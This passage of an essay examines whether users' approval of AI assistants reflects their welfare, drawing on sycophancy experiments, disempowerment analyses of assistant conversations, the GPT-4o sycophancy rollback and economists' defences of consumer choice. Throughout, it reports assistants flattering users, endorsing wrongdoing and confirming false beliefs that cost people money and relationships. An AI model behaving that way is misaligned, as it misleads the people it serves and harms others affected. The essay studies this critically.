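Nussbaum has a reason to distrust this method, because people who are used to having little may not ask for more in a public meeting either. Sen can reply that a meeting includes other people, who may be used to different things and can say so. Hearing from them also offers some protection against the influence of assistants, but Ruan warns that AI can manipulate people and manufacture an appearance of consensus. A citizens' panel on how agreeable assistants should be would work best if its members had not all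 used the same assistant to prepare.

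## Do users approve of the assistant behaviour that serves them?

When a developer updates a model, it has ratings, usage figures and renewals to go on, because it can't convene a citizens' panel each time. The argument from user choice treats these as signs that an assistant serves its users. Sen argued that people's choices don't always promote their welfare. To find out whether this is true of AI assistants, researchers have to compare what users approve of with some other standard of what is good for them.

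Approval can mislead because a user's momentary approval may differ from her considered approval, either may differ from her welfare, and her interests may differ from other people's. Ruth might rate an answer highly tonight and regret following it next month. She might approve of it for years and still be worse off. Or it might suit her well at her sister's expense. Asking Ruth again after a month could uncover regret, but not a harm she never noticed or one that fell on her sister.

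### Agreement at someone else's expense

The best experiments so far concern sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than accuracy or good advice supports. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percent higher. The models also sided with the poster in 51 percent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, even though the forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. They endorsed 47 percent of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

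Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, since the three figures average 49 and a ratio to the forum's baseline of zero is undefined. The rates also exclude answers that neither endorsed nor criticised the action, so only 885 of the 3,027 general requests counted for a typical model. Newer models may flatter less, since Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

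Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or disagreed with them. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with an agreeable or a critical model. The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

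| What people reported | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| They were willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| They would come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the agreeable replies more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent of those who had read agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had read critical ones.

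This is mainly evidence of a gap between the user's interest and other people's. The person owed an apology doesn't get one and can't rate the assistant's response. Users may also lose out if a friendship ends as a result, but the researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not follow anyone's relationships.

The researchers used the forum's verdict on who was at fault as their standard for the imagined conflicts. No crowd had judged the real conflicts, so they had to assume that more willingness to make amends was an improvement. It often is, but if Ruth's new manager really has treated her unfairly, an assistant that leaves her less inclined to apologise may be helping her.

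The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild agreement. We therefore can't tell how much of the preference came from liking flattery and how much from disliking being told off. A tactful assistant that asked Ruth how her manager might see things could be nearly as popular as one that praised her.

Cheng and colleagues separated agreement from warmth, which the trials of warm companions could not do. In the first experiment, they wrote each reply in both a friendly, human style and a neutral, machine-like one. Agreement made people more likely to return, while the friendly style made no reliable difference. But that comparison used a single written reply, and warmth may take longer to have an effect.

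Participants often described the agreeable models as objective, fair or honest. This matters for premise 2, that choices reveal preferences, because these people may have chosen as they did on the basis of a false belief. If they wanted an impartial opinion and thought they had found one, their approval is poor evidence that they wanted flattery.

Meng (2026) responded to the study in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, which had published it. Meng accepted that the experiments showed cause and effect but raised questions about method. The main objection, quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, was that highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to how people treat each other in life, where they flatter too. Meng also warned that less sycophantic assistants might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use. In their published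 response, Cheng and colleagues agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict, and got similar results with paid online workers.

Meng has a good objection to the 49 percent figure, since Ruth's friends would probably take her side more often than strangers do. The objection is weaker against the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply and used the forum only to decide who was in the wrong.

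### Approval before and after regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of regret in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, a language model graded the transcripts, and the researchers checked its grades against human ones on a separate sample.

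They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions go against those values. Anthropic illustrates this with someone who is thinking of leaving a job, as Ruth was. An assistant could mislead her about which other roles would suit her. It could lead her to give more weight to pay or titles than she normally would. It could also write a cover letter that she sends even though it doesn't express what motivates her.

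This standard is more compatible with consumer sovereignty than a list of capabilities, because apart from accuracy it refers only to the user's own values. It also doesn't treat every lost skill as disempowering. Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered if she forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has satellite navigation. Ruth would be disempowered, though, if she forgot how to work out what mattered to her.

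Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. The severe form was rare:

| What the conversation could distort | Example of the severe form | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
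| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild forms appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Personal subjects were riskier than technical ones. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those about software. Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

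Sharma and colleagues compared these grades with approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgements or actions. This held across subjects, so the reason isn't merely that people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

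Ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had actually acted against her values or made a judgement that wasn't her own. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote, then told Claude "it wasn't me". This suggests a gap between momentary and considered approval, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers found these cases largely by looking for expressions of regret, and someone who has just complained about an assistant's advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs up. They also compared different conversations, without a record of the same person rating the same advice before and after following it.

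The sample is also limited because few users rate their conversations, and those who do tend to have had an unusually good or bad one. A user who regretted the advice a month later but never told Claude would still count as satisfied.

### Approval that outlasts the harm

An important exception was that ratings stayed above average when people appeared to have adopted false beliefs through a conversation and, in some cases, acted on them. In one group of about 50 such cases, users had come to believe in, for example, coordinated surveillance or vast frauds. Some lost money, damaged their relationships or risked legal trouble, and most continued to hold the beliefs.

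This is the clearest sign in the data of a gap between approval and welfare. It is bad for someone to lose her savings over a conspiracy that doesn't exist, and we can say so without a complete theory of the good life. Asking these users for their considered opinion wouldn't remove the gap, because as long as they hold the belief, they have reason to be grateful to the assistant that confirmed it. But such signs appeared in only about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and some of these people might have found encouragement elsewhere if Claude had disagreed with them.

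For ordinary users, there is more evidence of missing benefits than of harm. In a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, people readily followed an AI's personal advice but saw no lasting improvement in wellbeing. People also liked the warm companions, which brought no measurable benefit either. So approval can be a poor sign of benefit even when nobody is worse off.

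### Wanting to be told what to do

Sharma and colleagues offer two explanations for the high ratings: people's short-term preferences conflict with their long-term interests, and people have a robust desire to defer. Anthropic adds that these users were not passively manipulated. They asked what they should do or whether they were wrong, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance.

The second explanation would support the authority claim. Ruth said it was a relief not to have to decide. If she meant it and knew what she was giving up, her high rating is not a mistake, and an assistant that kept returning the decision to her would be overruling her. People reasonably defer to doctors, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring is not disempowering in itself.

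The way they measured disempowerment potential makes this explanation more plausible. A conversation scored higher for value judgements and actions when the user handed them over to Claude. We would expect people who ask for a decision and get one to be pleased.

Users' desire to defer explains much less about false beliefs. Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by validating what they already thought, and users are hardly deferring when the opinion was theirs to begin with. Someone who asks whether her colleagues are plotting against her presumably wants to know whether they are, and a confident yes serves that wish only if it is true.

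Researchers could separate the explanations by telling users how often an assistant simply agrees with people and then asking whether they still want its verdict. A yes would be much stronger evidence that a user had chosen to defer to the assistant. Someone other than the assistant would have to ask the question.

### What ratings teach an assistant

Carroll and colleagues' examples showed why training on approval can reward a system for influencing its user. Whether real training has this effect depends partly on what the reward model has learned. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each prompt 32 times, and checked which answers the reward model preferred.

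Selecting the answers that this reward model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The thumbs-up data would suggest a worse result, since users seemed to favour such conversations, but the model would still give developers little protection against these replies. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

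*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a developer trains a model directly on people's preferences. In 2023, 1,500 people rated answers from various language models. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model trained on everyone's ratings together. The third also learned a separate adjustment for each person from that person's own ratings. The fourth had no extra training but received a written description of the user.

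| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating out of 100, compared with ordinary model | Price people would pay per week, compared with ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with individual adjustments | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | | |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

People clearly preferred the models trained on human ratings, but tailoring the training to each person made little difference. When people ranked the models after a full conversation, the model tailored to them had no reliable lead over the one trained on pooled ratings. Personalising with written descriptions did worse than not personalising at all, partly because those models gave shorter answers, though it might work better with larger models. The prices were hypothetical.

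The small gain from tailoring suggests that people from dozens of countries share many preferences about answers. A developer that can offer only one default can therefore pool their ratings without necessarily leaving most of them with an assistant they dislike. But the shared preferences include a taste for flattery. On scales from 1 to 10, training on ratings raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, friend-like behaviour by 0.63 and specificity (concrete and tailored content) by 0.46. People gave higher ratings to answers with more of each trait, even after Kirk, Liu and colleagues adjusted for length.

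Multiplying each trait's increase by its link to ratings gives a rough idea of how much it mattered. Specificity accounts for about 2.2 points of the improvement, sycophancy for 1.1 and friend-like behaviour for 0.7. These are correlations, so the traits may not have caused the higher ratings. Still, the calculation suggests that specificity, which is useful to users, raised approval about twice as much as flattery did. A developer that ignored ratings altogether would lose the useful specificity along with the flattery.

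The study also shows that different measures of approval often disagree. Users spoke first or wrote most to the model they rated or ranked highest in only 30 to 39 percent of cases. Even when they rated and ranked the models within minutes of each other, they chose the same favourite only 69 percent of the time. A developer may therefore build a different assistant if it measures approval by engagement than if it asks users for their opinion.

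Kirk, Liu and colleagues used participants' own preferences as their only standard and did not check how the participants fared afterwards. *PRISM-X* therefore shows which behaviour participants approve of, but not whether their approval conflicts with anyone's welfare. The researchers rely on other work for that question, including Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

One of their results is evidence against the view that AI use quickly changes what people want. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of participants who used language models every day rose from 5 to 32 percent, but 92 percent agreed that the description of their ideal AI they had written in 2023 still fitted. Their wants may have been stable, but a general wish such as "be honest with me" can stay the same while a person's idea of an honest answer changes.

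### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to trust its users' approval. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flatter people, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

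OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company sided with the users and launched it on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and said that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

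OpenAI was describing a gap between what users approve of in the moment and what they approve of on reflection. But the update lasted only a few days, which was too short to learn whether the people who liked it would have tired of it. The company relied on its own written rules for its models, which discourage sycophancy, and on its staff's judgement. It may well have been right, but it put its own view of good behaviour above its test users' approval.

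OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), users objected so strongly that the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. Some users had become attached to its people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) said it restored the model because some subscribers had asked for more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model.

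OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. That figure probably understates demand, since most people use ChatGPT free and could not have chosen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users began building their own versions as the date approached. In October, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that supporters were still campaigning and asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that would let other people run it. Outside developers can still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that access will end in January 2027.

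Some of these people had used GPT-4o for more than a year, could compare it with its successor and still wanted it back months later. Their approval is closer to considered approval than a thumbs-up rating is. But people can want an assistant more while liking it less, as some users of the warm companions did. Campaigners who know what suits them might therefore sign the same petition as campaigners who have become dependent.

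The retirement gave researchers an unusual chance to tell them apart, because everyone lost the model in ChatGPT on the same day, whether or not they were ready to give it up. Researchers could follow former users for six months, alongside similar people whose favourite model stayed available, to see whether the former users' sleep, work and friendships got better or worse and whether they still missed the model.

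## Defences of consumer sovereignty that allow for changing preferences

A defender of consumer sovereignty could argue that no one needs to sort the people who campaigned for GPT-4o into those who know what suits them and those who have become dependent. They wanted the model, many would have paid for it, and a well-run market would let them have it. The economist Robert Sugden has developed this argument into a theory that does not require people's wants to be stable, consistent or independent of what is on sale. Much of what Galbraith, Elster and Sen wrote about wants could therefore be true without undermining his theory.

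### The opportunity to get what one comes to want

Behavioural economists have found that people's choices often shift with the context, such as how the options are described. Sugden concluded that people may have no coherent preferences for a market to satisfy. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), he proposed judging an economy by what people are able to get, whatever they turn out to want. *Opportunity and Preference Learning* argues that this is closer to what "sovereignty" means, since a sovereign says what she wants and her subjects obey, rather than reporting her preferences to an observer who decides how much weight to give them.

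Under the opportunity criterion, people must be able to make any feasible combination of trades among themselves that they might all want. Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, defines this exactly for an economy in which people exchange things they already own:

- A person's opportunity set contains every change in her holdings of goods and money that she is free to choose.
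- A combination of changes, one for each person, is feasible if the gains and losses of each good add up to zero.
- A change is dominated for someone if her opportunity set contains another that gives her more money and is otherwise the same.

An economy meets the criterion if the changes people choose are feasible together and every feasible combination they are not free to choose includes a change that is dominated for somebody.

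Suppose Ruth has four jars of honey, Martin has £30 and no honey, and anyone can buy or sell honey at £5 a jar. If both would like Ruth to sell Martin two jars for £10, they can do it. A sale of two jars for £6 is not among their opportunities, but it is dominated for Ruth, who could get £10 for the same two jars. If the government limited each buyer to one jar, the economy would fail the criterion, because Ruth and Martin might both want the two-jar sale and be unable to make it.

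Sugden's opportunity criterion does not depend on what people want. A shopper might want honey when he sees it beside fresh bread and lose interest when he sees it beside the marmalade. An economist could not say whether honey satisfied his preferences, but could say that he was free to buy some. Sugden proved that every competitive equilibrium meets the criterion, assuming only that people prefer more money to less. Because each good has a single price, a trade within a group cannot change the total market value of what the group owns. Either everyone's holdings keep their value, so they could all make the trade at market prices, or somebody's holdings lose value, and she could buy the same goods in the market and have money left over.

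In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden explains why opportunity is worth having by imagining someone choosing a pension plan at the age of 30. She can know that a larger pension is better for her without knowing whether she will eventually want a world cruise or a bequest for stray dogs. Similarly, in January Ruth can want to have a choice of assistants in December without knowing which one she will prefer then. Sugden calls a person with this attitude a responsible agent. She treats her future preferences as her own, even if they are not the ones she would like to have.

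This avoids the problem that made all eight of Carroll and colleagues' objectives fail. Nobody has to decide whether to judge the year by Ruth's preferences in January or in December, because she makes each decision using the preferences she has when it arises.

The hardest cases are people who want to limit their own future choices, as Alice did when she asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The economist Christian Schubert raised such cases as an objection, which Sugden partly accepted. In a competitive market, people can buy both constraints and ways to escape them, so Alice could buy a strict assistant on Monday and a lenient one on Friday. Sugden agreed that some people would choose outside enforcement, for instance against addictive products, but thought such cases were exceptional. They may be more common among users of AI companions, since nearly a quarter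 of the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want the AI more while liking it less.

Sugden made another concession to two critics, Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, who had discussed a small German town where a hypermarket opens. The shop might change its customers' preferences, and the change might then spread to residents who never shop there, leaving them feeling less in control of their lives. Sugden admitted that his book had not considered this possibility. Assistants could affect their users' friends in the same way.

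### Who decides what people have reason to value

Sen also cared about freedom more than satisfaction, but he defined capability as the freedom to achieve what people have reason to value. Sugden objected to the phrase "have reason to value". *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* (2011) summarises his charge that the phrase allows society or a theorist to judge what is best for people and perhaps to restrict their liberty on that basis. He preferred Mill's position, which leaves people free to act on their own desires. If Ruth finds it a relief not to decide, then on Sugden's view a citizens' panel has no standing to correct her, even if it thinks she has reason to value deciding.

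The same article finds that the charge succeeds only if we read Sen narrowly, and that Sen rejected the narrow version because it left too little room for liberty. It also argues that Nussbaum, whose list of capabilities was Sugden's main evidence, follows Mill in letting people act on whatever desires they have as long as they don't harm others.

Sen's approach also covers how opportunities are distributed, which Sugden notes his own criterion does not address. The honey market would still meet that criterion if Martin had only £4 and could not afford a single jar. Sugden has a good argument against overruling Martin about honey, but we need something more like Sen's approach to take into account that he can't afford any.

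### Opportunities a person never notices

Sugden (2025), in *The market as a public space*, explains why it matters that everyone knows the price. From the 1850s, department stores in Paris, New York and Philadelphia began putting price tags on their goods, so customers could look around without haggling or worrying that showing interest in something would raise its price. Sugden thinks this is especially valuable to people who form their preferences while browsing. Someone shopping for a coat, for example, may have no view about shades of green until she sees which ones the shop has.

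He argues that if opportunities have moral value, it also matters morally that people can identify them and make choices they consider well judged. He therefore proposes a presumption in favour of public offers, which are open to everyone on the same terms. Sellers would need a good reason to vary their terms based on what they had inferred about a customer's tastes, knowledge or earlier searches.

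Sugden sets aside the power of internet platforms and supermarkets to determine which offers customers notice. With an AI assistant, that power is the main difficulty. Suppose 300 employers are hiring accountants and Ruth's assistant mentions three. The other 297 would still consider her, so her opportunity set is no smaller, but she will apply to three at most.

Leaving out 297 employers is not necessarily wrong, because Ruth could not have read 300 advertisements carefully and any list has to put something first. It matters more why the assistant picked those three and whether she can find out about the rest. Sugden's conditions for a public offer prohibit unnecessary obstacles to learning about the offer but allow persuasion that does not deceive. Under these conditions, a model in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop could praise a sponsored book warmly, but it could not hide that it had been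 instructed to promote it. Sugden and Bruce Lyons would also forbid sellers to exploit visibly vulnerable customers. An assistant that Ruth talks to late at night is better placed than a shopkeeper to see when she is vulnerable.

A defender of opportunity can accept all these rules without judging anyone's tastes, because they concern what people can find out rather than what is worth wanting. The rules give less protection when an assistant hides no options but influences what its user thinks to look for. If months of conversation have convinced Ruth that she belongs in accountancy, a complete list of accountancy jobs won't remind her that she once wanted to teach.

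### A presumption for informed choices

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends choice mainly for its effect on welfare. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), he proposes that regulators begin by respecting people's choices about their own lives, provided those choices are adequately informed and free enough from behavioural biases, which are predictable mistakes such as giving too little weight to the future. Even an informed choice can lose this protection if it would make the person's life much worse.

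Sunstein bases the presumption on Mill and Hayek's view that people usually know far more about their own circumstances than any official does. He adds that to choose well, we must know how we feel now and also predict how we will feel later, sometimes after our preferences have changed unexpectedly.

The presumption would not apply to Ruth's choice at first if, like many of Cheng and colleagues' participants, she mistook an agreeable assistant for an objective one. If someone showed her how often it agreed with people and she still wanted it, the presumption would apply, and a regulator would need serious evidence of harm to overrule her. This standard is more demanding than the argument from user choice, which treats her choice the same before and after she learns this.

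Sugden objects that the informed, unbiased person whose choices Sunstein respects may not exist. He discusses an experiment in which people valued the same investment described in two ways, for example as £100 growing to £197 in ten years or as £100 earning 7 percent a year. People who don't understand compound interest may value the two differently, and the researchers treated the answer based on the final sum as the correct one. Sugden replies that the final sum and the rate of return are like two languages, and neither is more correct than the other.

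By the same reasoning, if Ruth wants encouragement at night and scrutiny in the morning, we can't call one of these wants a bias without first deciding when she is thinking clearly. In Sugden's rough paraphrase, Sunstein answers that people's mistakes are often so obvious and so serious that regulators needn't define error before acting. That seems right when the mistake is about a fact, such as whether an assistant is impartial, but it is less convincing when the supposed mistake is wanting encouragement at night.

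### Tools that correct the chooser

AI might also help people meet Sunstein's conditions. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) discusses Choice Engines, AI tools authorised or required by law that supply missing information and counteract biases while leaving the final choice to the user. He thinks such tools can respect differences in what people care about by adapting to each person. A Choice Engine might calculate a car's fuel costs from the buyer's own mileage, or show Ruth how long her savings would last whenever she drafted a resignation letter after midnight.

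Sunstein wants legal safeguards for such tools because ill-informed or self-interested people might use them to exploit the biases they are meant to correct, and because the tools might deceive or manipulate their users. In *Brave new world?*, Sunstein (2025) adds that Choice Engines might have biases of their own, including some that no human has.

The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, argues that the greatest danger is a Choice Engine that works. Sunstein relies on Mill's claim that people know their own circumstances best, which AI could make less true. But Mill also argued in *On Liberty* that judgement and other human faculties "are exercised only in making a choice" and, like muscles, improve only with use. On this view, choosing is valuable partly because it improves people's ability to choose.

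Someone who accepts a Choice Engine's recommendation may get a better car than she would have picked herself, but she gets no practice in working out what she wants from a car. This hardly matters for a single purchase. If she makes every important decision this way for ten years, she could lose the ability to judge her options, even if she still has all of them. The better the tool's recommendations are, the more sensible it is to defer to them, and the less practice she gets. Another question in the essay is who decides what counts as a bias. If the tool classes a person's fondness for late suppers as a failure of self-control, it is correcting her by a standard it set itself.

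As early evidence, the essay cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice assignments but 17 percent lower on exams taken without it. This supports the claim that help can replace practice, but the study tested schoolwork rather than decisions about how to live, and the ten-year decline remains a prediction.

The argument from Mill is also stronger for some choices than for others. A person has limited time, and if a Choice Engine picks her home insurance, she can spend the evening thinking about whether to leave her job. A tool that prompted Ruth for her view before showing its recommendation could inform her judgement without replacing it.

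Mill's argument is awkward for some defenders of choice as well as for critics, because it gives a reason to let Ruth choose her own assistant and a reason to worry if she chooses one that makes her choices for her. Sugden avoids this tension by refusing to tie the value of liberty to becoming a certain kind of person. In his theory, someone who hands over all her decisions has used one of her opportunities. This view is consistent, but it leaves him with little to say about whether she will be able to use later opportunities.

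### How many rivals it takes

Sugden's and Sunstein's defences both require Ruth to have alternatives, as did Hayek's, which relied on rival sellers to offset each other's influence. She can choose among assistants from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Users also have some power over these companies, as OpenAI showed when it brought back GPT-4o. But the six companies sell much the same thing, so they do little to offset each other's influence.

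To see when competition between developers produces variety, suppose 60 percent of users prefer an agreeable assistant and 40 percent prefer a frank one. Suppose also that users divide evenly among the developers that offer the kind they prefer, and accept the other kind if no developer offers it.

| Number of developers | Each one's share if all are agreeable | Share of a developer that alone turns frank |
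|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 33% | 40% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% |

With only two developers, neither gains by offering a frank assistant, and the two-fifths of users who want one go without. With three or more, at least one developer gains by offering it, so competition serves this minority without anyone having to decide that frankness is good for people, as Hayek would have hoped.

Suppose that a few years of agreeable assistants reduce the share of users who prefer frankness from 40 to 30 percent. With three developers, offering a frank assistant is no longer profitable, because 30 percent is less than the third of the market a developer would get by being agreeable like the other two. The frank assistant disappears, which looks like an ordinary response to demand. A fourth developer would make it profitable again, and so might one company that offered both kinds as settings, which costs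 much less than building two cars. So the number of rivals matters, but the number needed to keep a frank assistant available rises as the products change their users' tastes.

Developers face similar pressures in training. Many adjust their models towards answers that people rate highly, and if people everywhere enjoy agreement, rival companies' models will tend to become more agreeable without any collusion. The 11 leading models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users' actions far more often, on average, than human advisers did. We would expect this from a shared incentive, though the models could also resemble one another because they learn from similar text. Competition could reverse this trend if enough users came to distrust flattery and could tell which assistants avoided it.

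### Stored memory and connected accounts

Even a user who knows of a better assistant may not switch to it. In *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, Daniel Castro (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes how quickly companies have added memory to their assistants. In 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to past conversations. In 2026, Google introduced tools that connect its Gemini assistant to a user's email, photos and searches. Microsoft has announced similar features. Castro argues that people like these features because they don't want to keep repeating themselves.

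The same convenience makes it hard to switch assistants. Suppose a frank assistant would be worth £2 a month more to Ruth than her current one, but she would have to teach it about her work, family and finances, which she would pay £60 to avoid. The benefit would take 30 months to make up for that effort, and by then both products would probably have changed a great deal.

Personal agents could make switching even harder, because they act for users as well as answering questions. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, report that Meta's Muse can research products and buy them with the user's approval. Castro notes that newer AI tools increasingly have access to people's calendars, shopping accounts and financial services. A newcomer could still win customers quickly if people are willing to try a new agent, but trying a second agent is much easier than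 leaving one that has handled their shopping and finances for two years.

Castro recommends that users be able to move their profiles from one service to another. This would make switching easier, but it could also carry over the old assistant's influence, which was the reason to switch. If Ruth's profile records that she responds well to encouragement, a frank assistant that imports it may start by encouraging her. She would do better if she could transfer the facts about her life without the old assistant's conclusions about what she likes.

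An assistant's memory of its users may do less to keep them from switching than companies hope. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, assistants that knew more about their users seemed no more useful to them. But the experiment lasted only five days, and the assistants gave advice but did not manage anyone's accounts.

### Advertising and private conversation

If an assistant takes payment for recommendations, sellers compete to pay its developer rather than to win over its users. Suppose two colleges offer equally good bookkeeping courses, but one makes £50 on each student while the other charges more and makes £200. The more expensive college can pay up to four times as much for each student the assistant sends it, so users are more likely to hear about the worse deal. More competition between colleges might only raise the developer's income.

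A rival developer could refuse such payments and advertise the fact. Users would struggle to check this claim, however, because many people in the shopping experiments did not notice when a model was steering them. Subscriptions reduce a developer's need for advertising money but don't prevent it from taking commissions too.

Hayek's other offset was the example of fellow consumers, much of which used to be publicly visible. Sugden describes a driver who needs petrol in an unfamiliar area. After passing a few filling stations with large price signs, she has a fair idea of what local people are willing to pay, without having spoken to any of them. Ruth sees only her own conversations, so she has no similar way to tell how her assistant compares with others. Her sister can notice that Ruth has become less decisive, but may not connect the change with conversations she has never seen.

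Published tests could serve the same purpose as the price signs. When researchers put the same questions to 11 models and report how often each one agrees, users get a comparison they couldn't make themselves. It is less reliable than a petrol price, because every driver pays the price on the sign, while an assistant that remembers Ruth may respond differently to her than to a tester it has no record of.

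### Assistants on the buyer's side

Galbraith's consumer faced the sales departments of large corporations more or less alone. An AI assistant could give buyers some expertise by reading the small print of 20 insurance policies in a minute. It could also ask 20 sellers for a price without revealing how eager the buyer was, a protection that price tags used to provide.

Castro argues that personalisation helps people cope with too much information and find specialised products they would otherwise miss. He reports that recommendations accounted for more than 80 percent of viewing on Netflix by 2016 and, by some estimates, as much as 35 percent of Amazon's sales. These figures are good evidence that recommendations influence people but weaker evidence that they help, because a recommender that persuaded people to choose things that suited them poorly could produce the same figures. Castro's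 point that personalisation makes searching easier is more convincing, because a buyer who can compare more offers with less effort is harder to overcharge.

AI tools already do part of the buying. Guo and colleagues describe Muse and also an Amazon tool that can buy tens of millions of products from other merchants on request. Their mathematical model of how such tools affect prices and buyers has three products, A, B and C, of high, middle and low quality. A shopping platform carries two of them, while the AI can find all three. The AI either recommends the best two for the buyer to compare, which the researchers call assistance, or picks the best one for her to approve, which they call delegation.

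The buyers in the model know what they like but give too much weight to whatever stands out in a comparison, so an honest assistant can leave some of them worse off. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, a buyer starts on a platform that carries A and C.

| | Worth to her | Price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, she buys A | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| With the assistant, she could buy A | 100 | 56 | 44 |
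| With the assistant, she actually buys B | 80 | 42 | 38 |

Without an AI assistant, a consumer compares product A, which is worth 100 to her and costs 60, with product C, which is worth 40 and costs 30. A costs twice as much but is two and a half times as good, so its quality stands out and she buys it. The assistant then correctly tells her that her two best options are A, which now costs 56, and B, which is worth 80 and costs 42. A costs a third more than B but is only a quarter better, so the price stands out and she chooses B. B costs 18 less than she originally paid for A but is worth 20 less to her, so she is worse off even though A is still available at a lower price than before.

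Delegation would prevent this mistake, because the agent would choose A. But sellers adjust their prices to agents too. On a platform that carries both A and B, buyers without AI who overlook part of the difference in quality keep prices down. An agent takes the whole difference into account, so prices can go up.

Guo and colleagues find that AI assistance can benefit buyers as a group and raise the platform's profit when the platform carries the high- and middle-quality products. Delegation to AI can do the same when the platform carries the high- and low-quality products. A platform that can use AI tends to prefer delegation with the high- and middle-quality products. Compared with the best arrangement without AI, that choice may help both buyers and the platform, hurt both, or help one and hurt the other.

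These results come from a model in which the AI knows exactly what each buyer likes, ranks products honestly and never changes anyone's tastes. Buyers can therefore lose even if nobody manipulates them, and an assistant that took payment for its recommendations could harm them more. A better assistant might prevent the buyer's mistake by showing her A beside C, so that A's quality stood out again. But it would then be arranging the comparison to get her to choose A, and she would have to trust that it knew A was what she really wanted.

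## Other grounds for calling an assistant's values legitimate

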